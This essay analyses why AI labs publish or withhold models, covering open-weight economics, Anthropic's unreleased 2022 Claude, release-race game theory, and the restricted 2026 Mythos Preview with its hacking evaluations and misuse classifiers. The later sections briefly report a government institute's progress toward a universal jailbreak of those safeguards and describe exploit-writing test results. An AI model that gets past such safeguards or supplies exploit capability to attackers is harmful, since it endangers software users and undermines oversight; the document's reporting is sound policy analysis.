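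These releases fit the view better if it applies to models rather than to labs. Mistral and DeepSeek had little revenue from selling access to lose when they began. xAI released models it was replacing, and OpenAI released one that was weaker than its best. Each lab gave up relatively little income, which predicts these decisions much better than legal form does, since the owners ranged from venture capitalists to a nonprofit.

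Chinese labs may have another reason to release open weights. Many foreign companies do not want to send their data to servers in China, and open weights let them run a Chinese model on their own machines. A Chinese lab could therefore benefit from releasing weights even if it were no longer behind.

### Challengers that stay closed

Some labs that trailed the leaders have kept their weights private. Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI when it launched Claude in 2023, but it did not release the model's weights. Amazon also trailed the leaders when it introduced its Nova models in December 2024, and it offered them only as a paid service.

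Two years later, on 1 December 2026, Amazon did publish the weights of Ergo, a model for software and office work. It said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Amazon was an ordinary listed company with a large cloud business both times, so neither its ownership nor its position behind the leaders can explain the change. But by late 2026 good open models from China were widely available, so charging for access to a weaker closed model would have been harder.

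Defenders of the view could reply that a challenger keeps its weights closed when it expects to catch up, because its future sales are worth more than its present ones. This is plausible for Anthropic, which did catch up. But outsiders seldom know what a lab expected, and defenders could say the same of any challenger that stayed closed. The view would be easier to test if labs published the sales forecasts they made before deciding whether to release weights.

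### Nonprofits that publish on principle

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had decided a year earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI argued that large companies could already build such models, and that safety researchers needed one they could examine. It released open models with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and 20 billion in 2022, before it became a nonprofit in 2023.

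When the research institute Ai2 released its OLMo language model in February 2024, it published the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the weights, so that scientists could study how the model had learned. Companies usually release less. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

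These nonprofits weaken the idea that nonprofit status itself makes a lab cautious about releases. A nonprofit doesn't need to sell access to its models, so it gives up little by either withholding a model or publishing the weights, and publishing may be what its mission requires. In its charter, OpenAI expected to publish less for safety reasons, while Ai2 treats openness as part of good science. Nonprofit status protects a lab's mission from investors whether that mission favors withholding or publishing.

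Ai2 was also more cautious in 2019, when it helped to stage the release of Grover because people could use it to write fake news. By 2024 many open models could do that, so withholding OLMo would have prevented little harm. The models Ai2 and EleutherAI have published are well behind the best closed ones, so their openness is poor evidence of what they would do with a model that gave people a dangerous new ability.

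### How far open models trail

If labs mainly publish the weights of models that are behind, the best open models should trail the best closed ones. Raschka measured this delay with an index that combines several tests. He counted back from the day a lab published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Open model | Lag behind closed models at release |
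| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI found a slightly larger average gap of four months for 2026, using a different index.

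The gap is wider in hacking and cyber defence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones. A British government institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public tests may understate the difference, because labs can train their models to do well on them. In results Amazon reported for DeepSWE, a public test, its own model Ergo scored 74.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 77.9, both ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3. Amazon also tested the models on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. On those, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. The tasks may have suited Opus for other reasons, but Amazon had no obvious motive to make its new model look worse than a competitor's.

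All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available, so they miss models that leading labs had finished but not released. If a lab holds back its best model for three months, the measured gap can be up to three months too small. If the leaders became more cautious about releasing models, open models would appear to be catching up.

The gap between the best closed and open models fits this view, but its size alone does not show that the view is right, because other explanations fit too. Labs may keep their strongest models closed because those are the most dangerous, and publish weaker ones because people can already do similar things with existing models. Labs that release their weights may also fall behind because they earn less money to spend on computing power.

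### How financial markets react

If openness transfers value from leading labs to everyone else, investors might react differently to open and closed releases. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) compared 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. The study measured how US bond yields, the returns investors receive for lending, changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, adjusting for the general trend in yields and for releases that came close together.

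Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. If the two kinds of release had the same effect, a difference this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases was less certain on its own, and in some checks Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the trend. Across all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

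Open models were usually weaker and more often Chinese, but neither a model's performance, its distance from the best models nor its country of origin consistently explained the pattern in yields. One possible reason is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems with borrowed money, which pushes yields up. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the results, which also assume that labs did not happen to release models when yields were moving for other reasons.

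Bond yields are also weak evidence of whether a lab benefits financially from openness. Share prices would be a more direct test. In January 2025 Nvidia, whose chips most AI labs use, lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day, and commentators blamed DeepSeek's R1. The evidence across many releases is weaker. In 2023 and 2024 the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences could have been due to chance. When the 2025 releases are included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases than around closed ones.

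## The view that founders' beliefs decide, and Anthropic's unreleased Claude of 2022

A challenger with a strong chatbot and no older business to protect has good commercial reasons to launch. Anthropic was in that position in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but it did not release its chatbot, Claude. The usual explanation is that the founders feared what a launch would set off. Competition does not easily explain the decision, because a launch could have put Anthropic ahead of better-funded rivals. Outside trustees could not have forced it either, because the company had not yet created its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

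On this view, release decisions follow from what a lab's leaders expect AI to do, and the lab's legal form only reflects those beliefs. Leaders who regard a chatbot as an ordinary product will launch it once it works well enough, while those who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and fear that competitors will cut corners may hold back even a model that would do little harm by itself.

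Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described two convictions behind the company in a February 2026 podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). The first was that AI models improve reliably as developers give them more data and computing power. The second was that such models would have enormous consequences for the economy, geopolitics and safety, so developers had to build them properly. When he worked at OpenAI, he thought its leaders were coming to accept the first idea but did not seriously hold the second. He gave a similar explanation in a July 2023 interview, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

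These beliefs came before the legal form. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (Time, 2024) that the founders' belief that AI is transformative led them to structure the company differently from OpenAI. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic recorded, one of them recalled arguing for a long time that they should start a nonprofit devoted to safety research. He said they eventually chose a company for pragmatic reasons, and Amodei said that AI had come to require a lot of capital. People with the same beliefs could therefore have run a different kind of organisation.

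Several of Anthropic's founders had also worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI. They helped hold back one model at a nonprofit and then held back another at a public benefit corporation, which suggests that they brought their caution with them. But colleagues who stayed at OpenAI had also worked on GPT-2, and OpenAI went on to launch ChatGPT.

Fear of AI is not enough to predict caution. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, Khaleej Times' reprint of a February 2023 New York Times article, reports that Sam Altman had said AI could kill everyone in the worst case. He still launched ChatGPT. The view works only if it refers to a narrower belief about whether releasing a particular model makes a bad outcome more likely. Inferring a leader's beliefs from a release and then using them to explain that release would be circular, so what the founders said before or near the time of the decision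 matters a great deal.

### The decision and who made it

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training Claude. Perrigo writes that the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and that Amodei knew releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune. He chose to continue internal safety testing instead. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Anthropic began giving a limited number of outsiders access to Claude around January 2023. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, dates the launch to March.

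Perrigo presents the choice as Amodei's own, while Amodei usually says "we". Neither describes a board vote. Anthropic was already a PBC, which allowed its directors to delay the launch but did not require them to. The trust came the following year, and by mid-2024 it still chose only one of the five directors.

Several early investors probably shared the founders' fears. Perrigo links Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative methods to try to do the most good and was early to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Such investors were less likely than most to demand a quick launch. The case supports the idea that founders' beliefs can produce caution when nobody important disagrees, but it is poor evidence of what happens when shareholders are impatient.

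### Changing accounts of the reasons

The account written closest to the event is Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), dated 8 March. Amodei gave his own account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) and another on the 2026 podcast. Co-founder Tom Brown discussed the decision in an August 2025 interview, summarized in Y Combinator's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025).

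| Account | When Claude was ready | Reasons for waiting | Length or cost of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Spring 2022 | To use Claude for safety research; care about demonstrating advanced capabilities | Not stated |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Summer 2022 | Further safety testing; fear of starting a race | Probably billions of dollars |
| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, 2025 | Just before ChatGPT | Doubts about the model's safety and about starting a race | Roughly six months |
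| Brown, in Y Combinator's interview, 2025 | Mid-2022 | Uncertain effects on society; systems for serving users not ready | Not stated |
| Amodei in The Singju Post, 2026 | 2022, before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race that would leave too little time for safety | Probably the lead in consumer AI |

The dates differ only slightly, and Anthropic may have kept refining the model after its main training in the spring, but the change in emphasis is more important. In the passage of *Core views* about withholding Claude, Anthropic wrote that it kept most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress. Elsewhere in the essay, it warned that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not specifically say that it had withheld Claude to avoid a race. By 2026, Amodei gave avoiding a race as the main reason and did not mention servers.

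On both later occasions Amodei was answering sceptical questions. His host at the Council asked for examples that would satisfy a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was marketing, and the podcast's host had asked whether the humility of AI executives was a pose. Someone defending their company's sincerity has an incentive to give the most admirable motive and leave out the mundane ones. *Core views* is better evidence, but Anthropic wrote it after ChatGPT's success and published it in the month it launched Claude.

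No public document from 2022 sets out the reasoning. The closest thing to a record is the recollection of a person who discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei that October. This person came away believing that the company would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to move first. If the recollection is accurate, Anthropic's argument about races predates ChatGPT. Other people who knew the company well have disputed that its staff regularly described such a policy.

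Anthropic explained in *Core views* that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk. It dropped that condition in March 2024 when it released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Amodei's description of the situation in 2022 as a "one-time overhang" could reconcile holding Claude back then with releasing Claude 3 later. Only a few companies knew how powerful chatbots had become before ChatGPT made it widely known, so a launch in 2022 would have revealed more than a later one. This distinction is reasonable, but a company that simply wanted to compete would also have dropped the condition once it could take the lead.

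### Money, servers and reputation

Anthropic may not have been able to launch a popular chatbot in 2022. Brown said the founders had not known whether they would make a product, according to InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, a transcript of the same interview. OpenAI had about 375 employees in early 2023 and still had frequent outages when ChatGPT ran short of processing power. Altman said an average conversation cost a few cents. At five cents a visit, ChatGPT's five million daily visits would have cost $250,000 a day, or about $90 million a year. Anthropic had raised more than that, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency firm FTX, but it also needed the money to train models.

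These limits better explain why Anthropic did not launch Claude to millions of people than why it did not release Claude at all. It could have used a waiting list, or sold access to a few developers, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI was short of computing power too. In a CNBC interview quoted by OODA Loop, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company had limited capacity before ChatGPT and thought of itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses.

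FTX collapsed in November 2022, too late to have caused a decision made that summer, but its collapse may have influenced the later decision to launch. Anthropic could no longer raise money from its largest backer, and by February it was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million from others. A company looking for investors benefits from having a product, especially after ChatGPT had shown how popular one could be. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, objected to *Core views* because Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to move faster.

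Anthropic's restraint also helped its reputation. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. Such a reputation helps a company recruit researchers and win cautious customers. Jack Clark, who had defended the staged release of GPT-2 and then co-founded Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money".

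The delay is more convincing evidence of sincerity if it was expensive. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made this argument in an October 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report studies costly signals, which are statements or actions that are credible because the sender would lose something by breaking its word. It gives Anthropic's delay as an example and classes it as an instalment cost, one incurred later rather than at the start. Toner was a director of OpenAI at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising its competitor.

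However, Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it was holding Claude back, so few outsiders could have received the signal. The founders also did not know how much they were giving up. Even at OpenAI, some employees expected ChatGPT to seem boring because it used an old model. Forbes quoted the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that none of them had been "that enamored by it" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The billions of dollars that Anthropic may have lost therefore do not measure what Amodei expected to lose when he made the decision.

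Fear of a race was probably a real reason for holding Claude back, since it fits what the founders had done at OpenAI and the little evidence from 2022. But Anthropic wasn't ready to launch, which made it easier to act on that fear. The same choice would have been much harder for a company with a finished product, spare servers and waiting customers.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November

OpenAI had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, which it planned to release early in 2023 together with a few chatbots. In mid-November an executive told employees to release a chatbot within two weeks. People with knowledge of OpenAI told the Times that some of its leaders worried rivals might upstage it by launching chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The leaders also thought that users' feedback on an older model would help improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3,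 and ChatGPT appeared 13 days later.

Other accounts give less weight to rivals. Forbes reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. It changed its mind in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting attention. Lightcap recalled that executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT, and that Altman favoured "just trying it".

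These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have put the chatbot aside, lost faith in the alternatives, and then hurried because it feared being second. The Times relied on anonymous sources, but OpenAI's executives had a reason to describe the launch as a casual experiment rather than part of a race. Fear of rivals probably influenced the launch date, but the evidence does not establish that it was the main cause.

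The Times did not name the rivals. Google had been demonstrating LaMDA to small groups, Meta had already released a chatbot that flopped, and Anthropic's founders were former colleagues of the people making the decision. After Anthropic published *Core views*, a commenter in an online discussion of the essay claimed that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's employees. The commenter thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

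That is a guess, as its author acknowledged. OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot to update, so it probably didn't get the basic idea from Claude. A rumour could more easily have affected the release date. If it did, Anthropic's restraint failed partly because OpenAI knew about the unreleased model.

Another participant replied that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic while Anthropic was still holding back. This participant ranked a lab's options from least to most likely to speed up AI development: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, publicising it with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers. By this ranking, Anthropic avoided the two worst options even if competitors found out about its model. The participant held OpenAI responsible for launching ChatGPT. A third person answered that an action can be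 very harmful even if worse ones were available.

### How much time the delay gained

Amodei estimated in 2026 that holding Claude back had probably gained the world a few months. Perrigo's dates support a similar figure. If Anthropic had launched Claude when it decided not to, the public would have had a powerful chatbot about three months before ChatGPT.

This compares withholding Claude with releasing it. Anthropic looks worse if the comparison is with never building Claude. OpenAI had meant to launch its chatbots alongside GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If OpenAI launched early only because of rumours about Claude, then building Claude sped up the release of chatbots by about as much as withholding it delayed them. The rumours were probably not the only reason, so the true speed-up from building Claude would be smaller.

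A delay also helps only if people use the extra time well. Anthropic published safety research during the delay, including a December 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. But governments paid little attention to chatbots until ChatGPT's launch, which Perrigo notes alerted regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei suspected that waiting had been right but told Perrigo it was "not totally clear-cut".

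### The prisoner's dilemma of release

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For AI labs, cooperating means holding a model back and betraying means releasing it. The invented points below combine each lab's profit with its benefit from a safer industry.

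| | Lab B holds back | Lab B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Lab A releases | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 points by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 point by releasing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both release and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had waited.

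These payoffs cannot describe Anthropic in 2022, because a lab with them would never hold back. But a founder's beliefs can change the payoffs. Suppose that a race starts as soon as either lab releases, and that A's founders fear the race enough to subtract another 3 points from every outcome that includes a release. If B waits, A now gets 2 points by releasing and 3 by waiting, so it waits. If B releases, the race has already begun, and A gets minus 2 by releasing too and minus 3 by waiting, so it releases. A therefore does best to wait until B releases and then release too, which is what Anthropic did.

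Game theorists call this an assurance game, because cooperation depends on each side being confident about the other. If A must choose without knowing what B will do, it should wait only if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to release. At 50%, both choices are worth zero on average. A rumour that a competitor has a chatbot nearly ready can push A's estimate above 50%, so even leaders who dread a race may start one to avoid being second.

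More competitors make restraint harder to sustain. If four rivals each have an independent 20% chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does is about 59%. But this example exaggerates the danger of waiting because it assumes the labs choose only once. Anthropic could watch what OpenAI did and launch a few months later, though with a smaller share of the market.

Amodei told Perrigo he wanted to change the industry so that labs no longer faced the dilemma. In the founders' recorded conversation, he said that in late 2022 he and Paul Christiano had begun discussing a possible limit on the scaling of AI models. The idea developed into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability without strong enough safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. In the assurance game, such pledges help if they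 convince each lab that the others will wait. But they were voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned in Perrigo's article that companies could easily set them aside for profit. He wanted governments, not companies, to set the thresholds.

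## The view that a model's dangers decide, and Claude Mythos Preview

Pledges such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suggest another explanation for release caution, that it depends more on how dangerous the particular model is than on who owns the lab. On this view, labs of every kind hold back a model that could plainly help people do serious harm until they have safeguards that prevent the harm, and they release models that could not.

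If a model's dangers determine how cautiously a lab releases it, a lab's caution should change as its models' abilities change, even while its owners and leaders stay the same. Labs with different owners should also be equally cautious with equally dangerous models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, is a better test of this view than GPT-2, because Anthropic could measure the ability that worried it before deciding whether to release the model.

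### The decision of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans for a general release. It instead gave the model to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). These organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote.

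Anthropic's researchers had tested how well the model could turn software flaws into exploits, which are working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced an exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully updated targets.

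Engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system and had a working exploit by the next morning. This matters as much as the scores, because a tool that gives amateurs an expert's abilities adds more danger than one that only experts can use.

Outside organizations also found a large improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led Mozilla to fix 22. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks.

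Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 to the public about two months earlier. The company's legal form and founders had not changed since then, so they cannot explain why it treated the two models differently. If the trustees advised limiting the rollout, as reported, they too were responding to what Mythos Preview could do.

### Wider access and the release of Fable 5

By 22 May, according to a second page titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs were much slower. Maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

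On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later it released a model of the same class to the public.

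That model, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because of the classifiers, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, according to Anthropic's system card. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic thus released most of the new model's abilities and withheld the hacking ability that had worried it in April, as one would expect if a model's dangers determine how cautiously a lab releases it.

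The speed of the change is harder to explain. Anthropic said on 2 June that sufficient safeguards did not exist, and on 9 June it called its safeguards robust enough. It cannot have built them in a week. Anthropic later said that government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had tested them for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. It may have been waiting for the results. But the results were not perfect, because in a short trial Britain's institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

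"Ready" was therefore Anthropic's judgement of its own product. If any safeguards a lab accepts count as sufficient, the view fits any release date and can't explain why a lab chose a particular one. The view needs a standard that someone sets before the release or that someone outside the lab checks.

### A game between lab, defender and attacker

Withholding a dangerous model from everyone would also keep it from attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), uses game theory to study when a lab should give it to defenders first. In the game, the lab first chooses how many weeks to keep its new model from attackers. It can release the model to a defender and an attacker at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender early. The defender and attacker then race over the same software flaws.

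The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, either on its own or by waiting for the patch and studying the changes, and write an exploit. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

For a single flaw, the average wait at each step is 1 divided by the weekly chance of success. Landolt and colleagues estimate that, with Mythos Preview, the weekly chance is 31% for finding the flaw and 26% for writing an exploit. The attacker therefore needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.31 + 1 ÷ 0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender has the same chance of finding the flaw, a 31% chance of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully, and then takes one week to ship it, for an average of about 10.2 weeks. The table repeats the calculation for each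 release policy, with Opus 4.6 as the older model, and leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | First on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Neither | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

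Giving both sides the better model makes both faster but lengthens the attacker's lead. The defender gets ahead only by having a more capable model than the attacker, and even then the advantage is modest. Landolt and colleagues assume that 11% of users install a patch each week, so about 83% are still exposed when the attacker is ready a week and a half later.

The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week of delay:

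payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld)

Landolt and colleagues measure both in units of the damage an attacker does in one week by exploiting an unpatched flaw. They work backwards from the last week of the race to find each side's best move at every stage, then compare the lab's payoff for every possible delay.

If there are two flaws and the lab loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, it does best by giving defenders 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Their welfare is then 3.48 units higher than with an immediate public release. The lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units from the delay, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. If it lost more than about 0.145 units a week, waiting 24 weeks would be worse for it than releasing at once, although a shorter wait might still be worthwhile.

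Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and judge from published test results. To allow for error, they varied the rates at random 150 times for each of four successive model releases. Early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of the trials, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But the random variation reflects only disagreement among the five simulated experts, who shared a model and could all be wrong in the same direction.

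Several other assumptions favour restricted release. The game has one defender, who always gets the model, whereas Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools. No attacker obtains the model through a partner, and no rival releases a similar model during the delay. The attacker cares only about doing damage, so it attacks more than a criminal who had to cover costs would. The benefits that ordinary customers lose during the delay count only if they are part of the lab's own cost.

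Anthropic waited nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June. That is much shorter than 24 weeks, but Fable 5's safeguards kept most of the new hacking ability from the public, so the defenders' head start did not fully end on 9 June. The game has no such option, because its models are either available to attackers or not. The game's defender also deals with at most three flaws at a time, while open-source maintainers had a backlog of hundreds.

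### Comparable models from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview. The two models had similar hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute found that an early version of GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of its expert-level hacking tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI did restrict versions intended for security work. In mid-April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defenders. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reports that individuals could verify their identity on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a similar variant of the newer GPT-5.5.

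| Model | 2026 | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Mid-April | Verified defenders, with plans for thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Late April | General release |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | 7 May | Limited preview |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | General release, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged requests |
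| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Glasswing partners |

The two labs agreed that the public should not have a strong model without hacking safeguards, but disagreed about when safeguards were good enough. A month after GPT-5.5's release, Anthropic was still writing that no company had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. OpenAI had evidently reached a different conclusion about its own model. The early version that the British institute tested may have differed from the one customers got, but a small difference in ability would not explain why OpenAI released its model generally while Anthropic limited its model to about 50 organisations.

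A model's danger is therefore a better predictor of whether a lab will restrict it than of how tightly the lab will do so. How tightly it does so also depends on how much risk the lab will accept, which its leaders' beliefs or its commercial position could influence. OpenAI's release may also have led Anthropic to release sooner. Once customers could buy a comparable model elsewhere, withholding Mythos Preview prevented less harm and lost more sales, so the danger view and the competition view both predict an earlier release.

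The labs' terms later became more alike. On 6 October Anthropic moved its partners into an expanded verification programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to join the programme. By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to the public with safeguards, while verified teams could use Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page lists a restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, as OpenAI's counterpart.

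Google is a weaker comparison. It was a Glasswing partner and later helped Anthropic draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, but neither role required it to withhold a model. Anthropic's November comparison gives no hacking score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so it doesn't show whether Google faced the same choice. Labs that publish weights would have difficulty copying Anthropic's solution, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers.

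### Publicity, computing power and price

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. OpenAI had faced a similar objection over GPT-2.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when it announced the model. It published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of its unpublished reports. These let anyone check later that a report existed in April, but they do not show that the flaw was serious. Mozilla's repairs and the British tests are better evidence that the model's ability was real. Schneier's argument about Anthropic's lead is stronger, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview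 so soon.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and it expanded Glasswing one day after making its listing plans public (9to5Mac, 2026). A reputation for having a uniquely powerful model and handling it responsibly would help with investors. But investors also want revenue, and a general release in April would have brought in more. The listing gave Anthropic reasons both to publicise the restriction and to end it quickly, so it does not clearly explain the decision.

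A shortage of computing power is a more plausible partial cause. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June and said it would restore that access when capacity allowed. If Anthropic could not serve everyone in June, it may have been even less able to in April. But a company that is only short of capacity can raise prices or use a waiting list. It does not need to choose customers who maintain critical software or build classifiers that target hacking.

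Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5 later did, which might also mean that Anthropic was using scarcity to charge a premium. But the high price may have reflected the cost of running the model. In June, Anthropic charged the same for the restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, as for Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Anthropic could have had all of these motives and also been concerned about harm. The motives explain the publicity, the price and perhaps the size of the first group better than they explain why Anthropic withheld hacking ability in particular.

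### The government's part

Anthropic was talking to American officials about Mythos Preview in April, but there is no good evidence that the officials made the company restrict the model. In June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. If so, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April was voluntary.

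On 12 June, after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply, but disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

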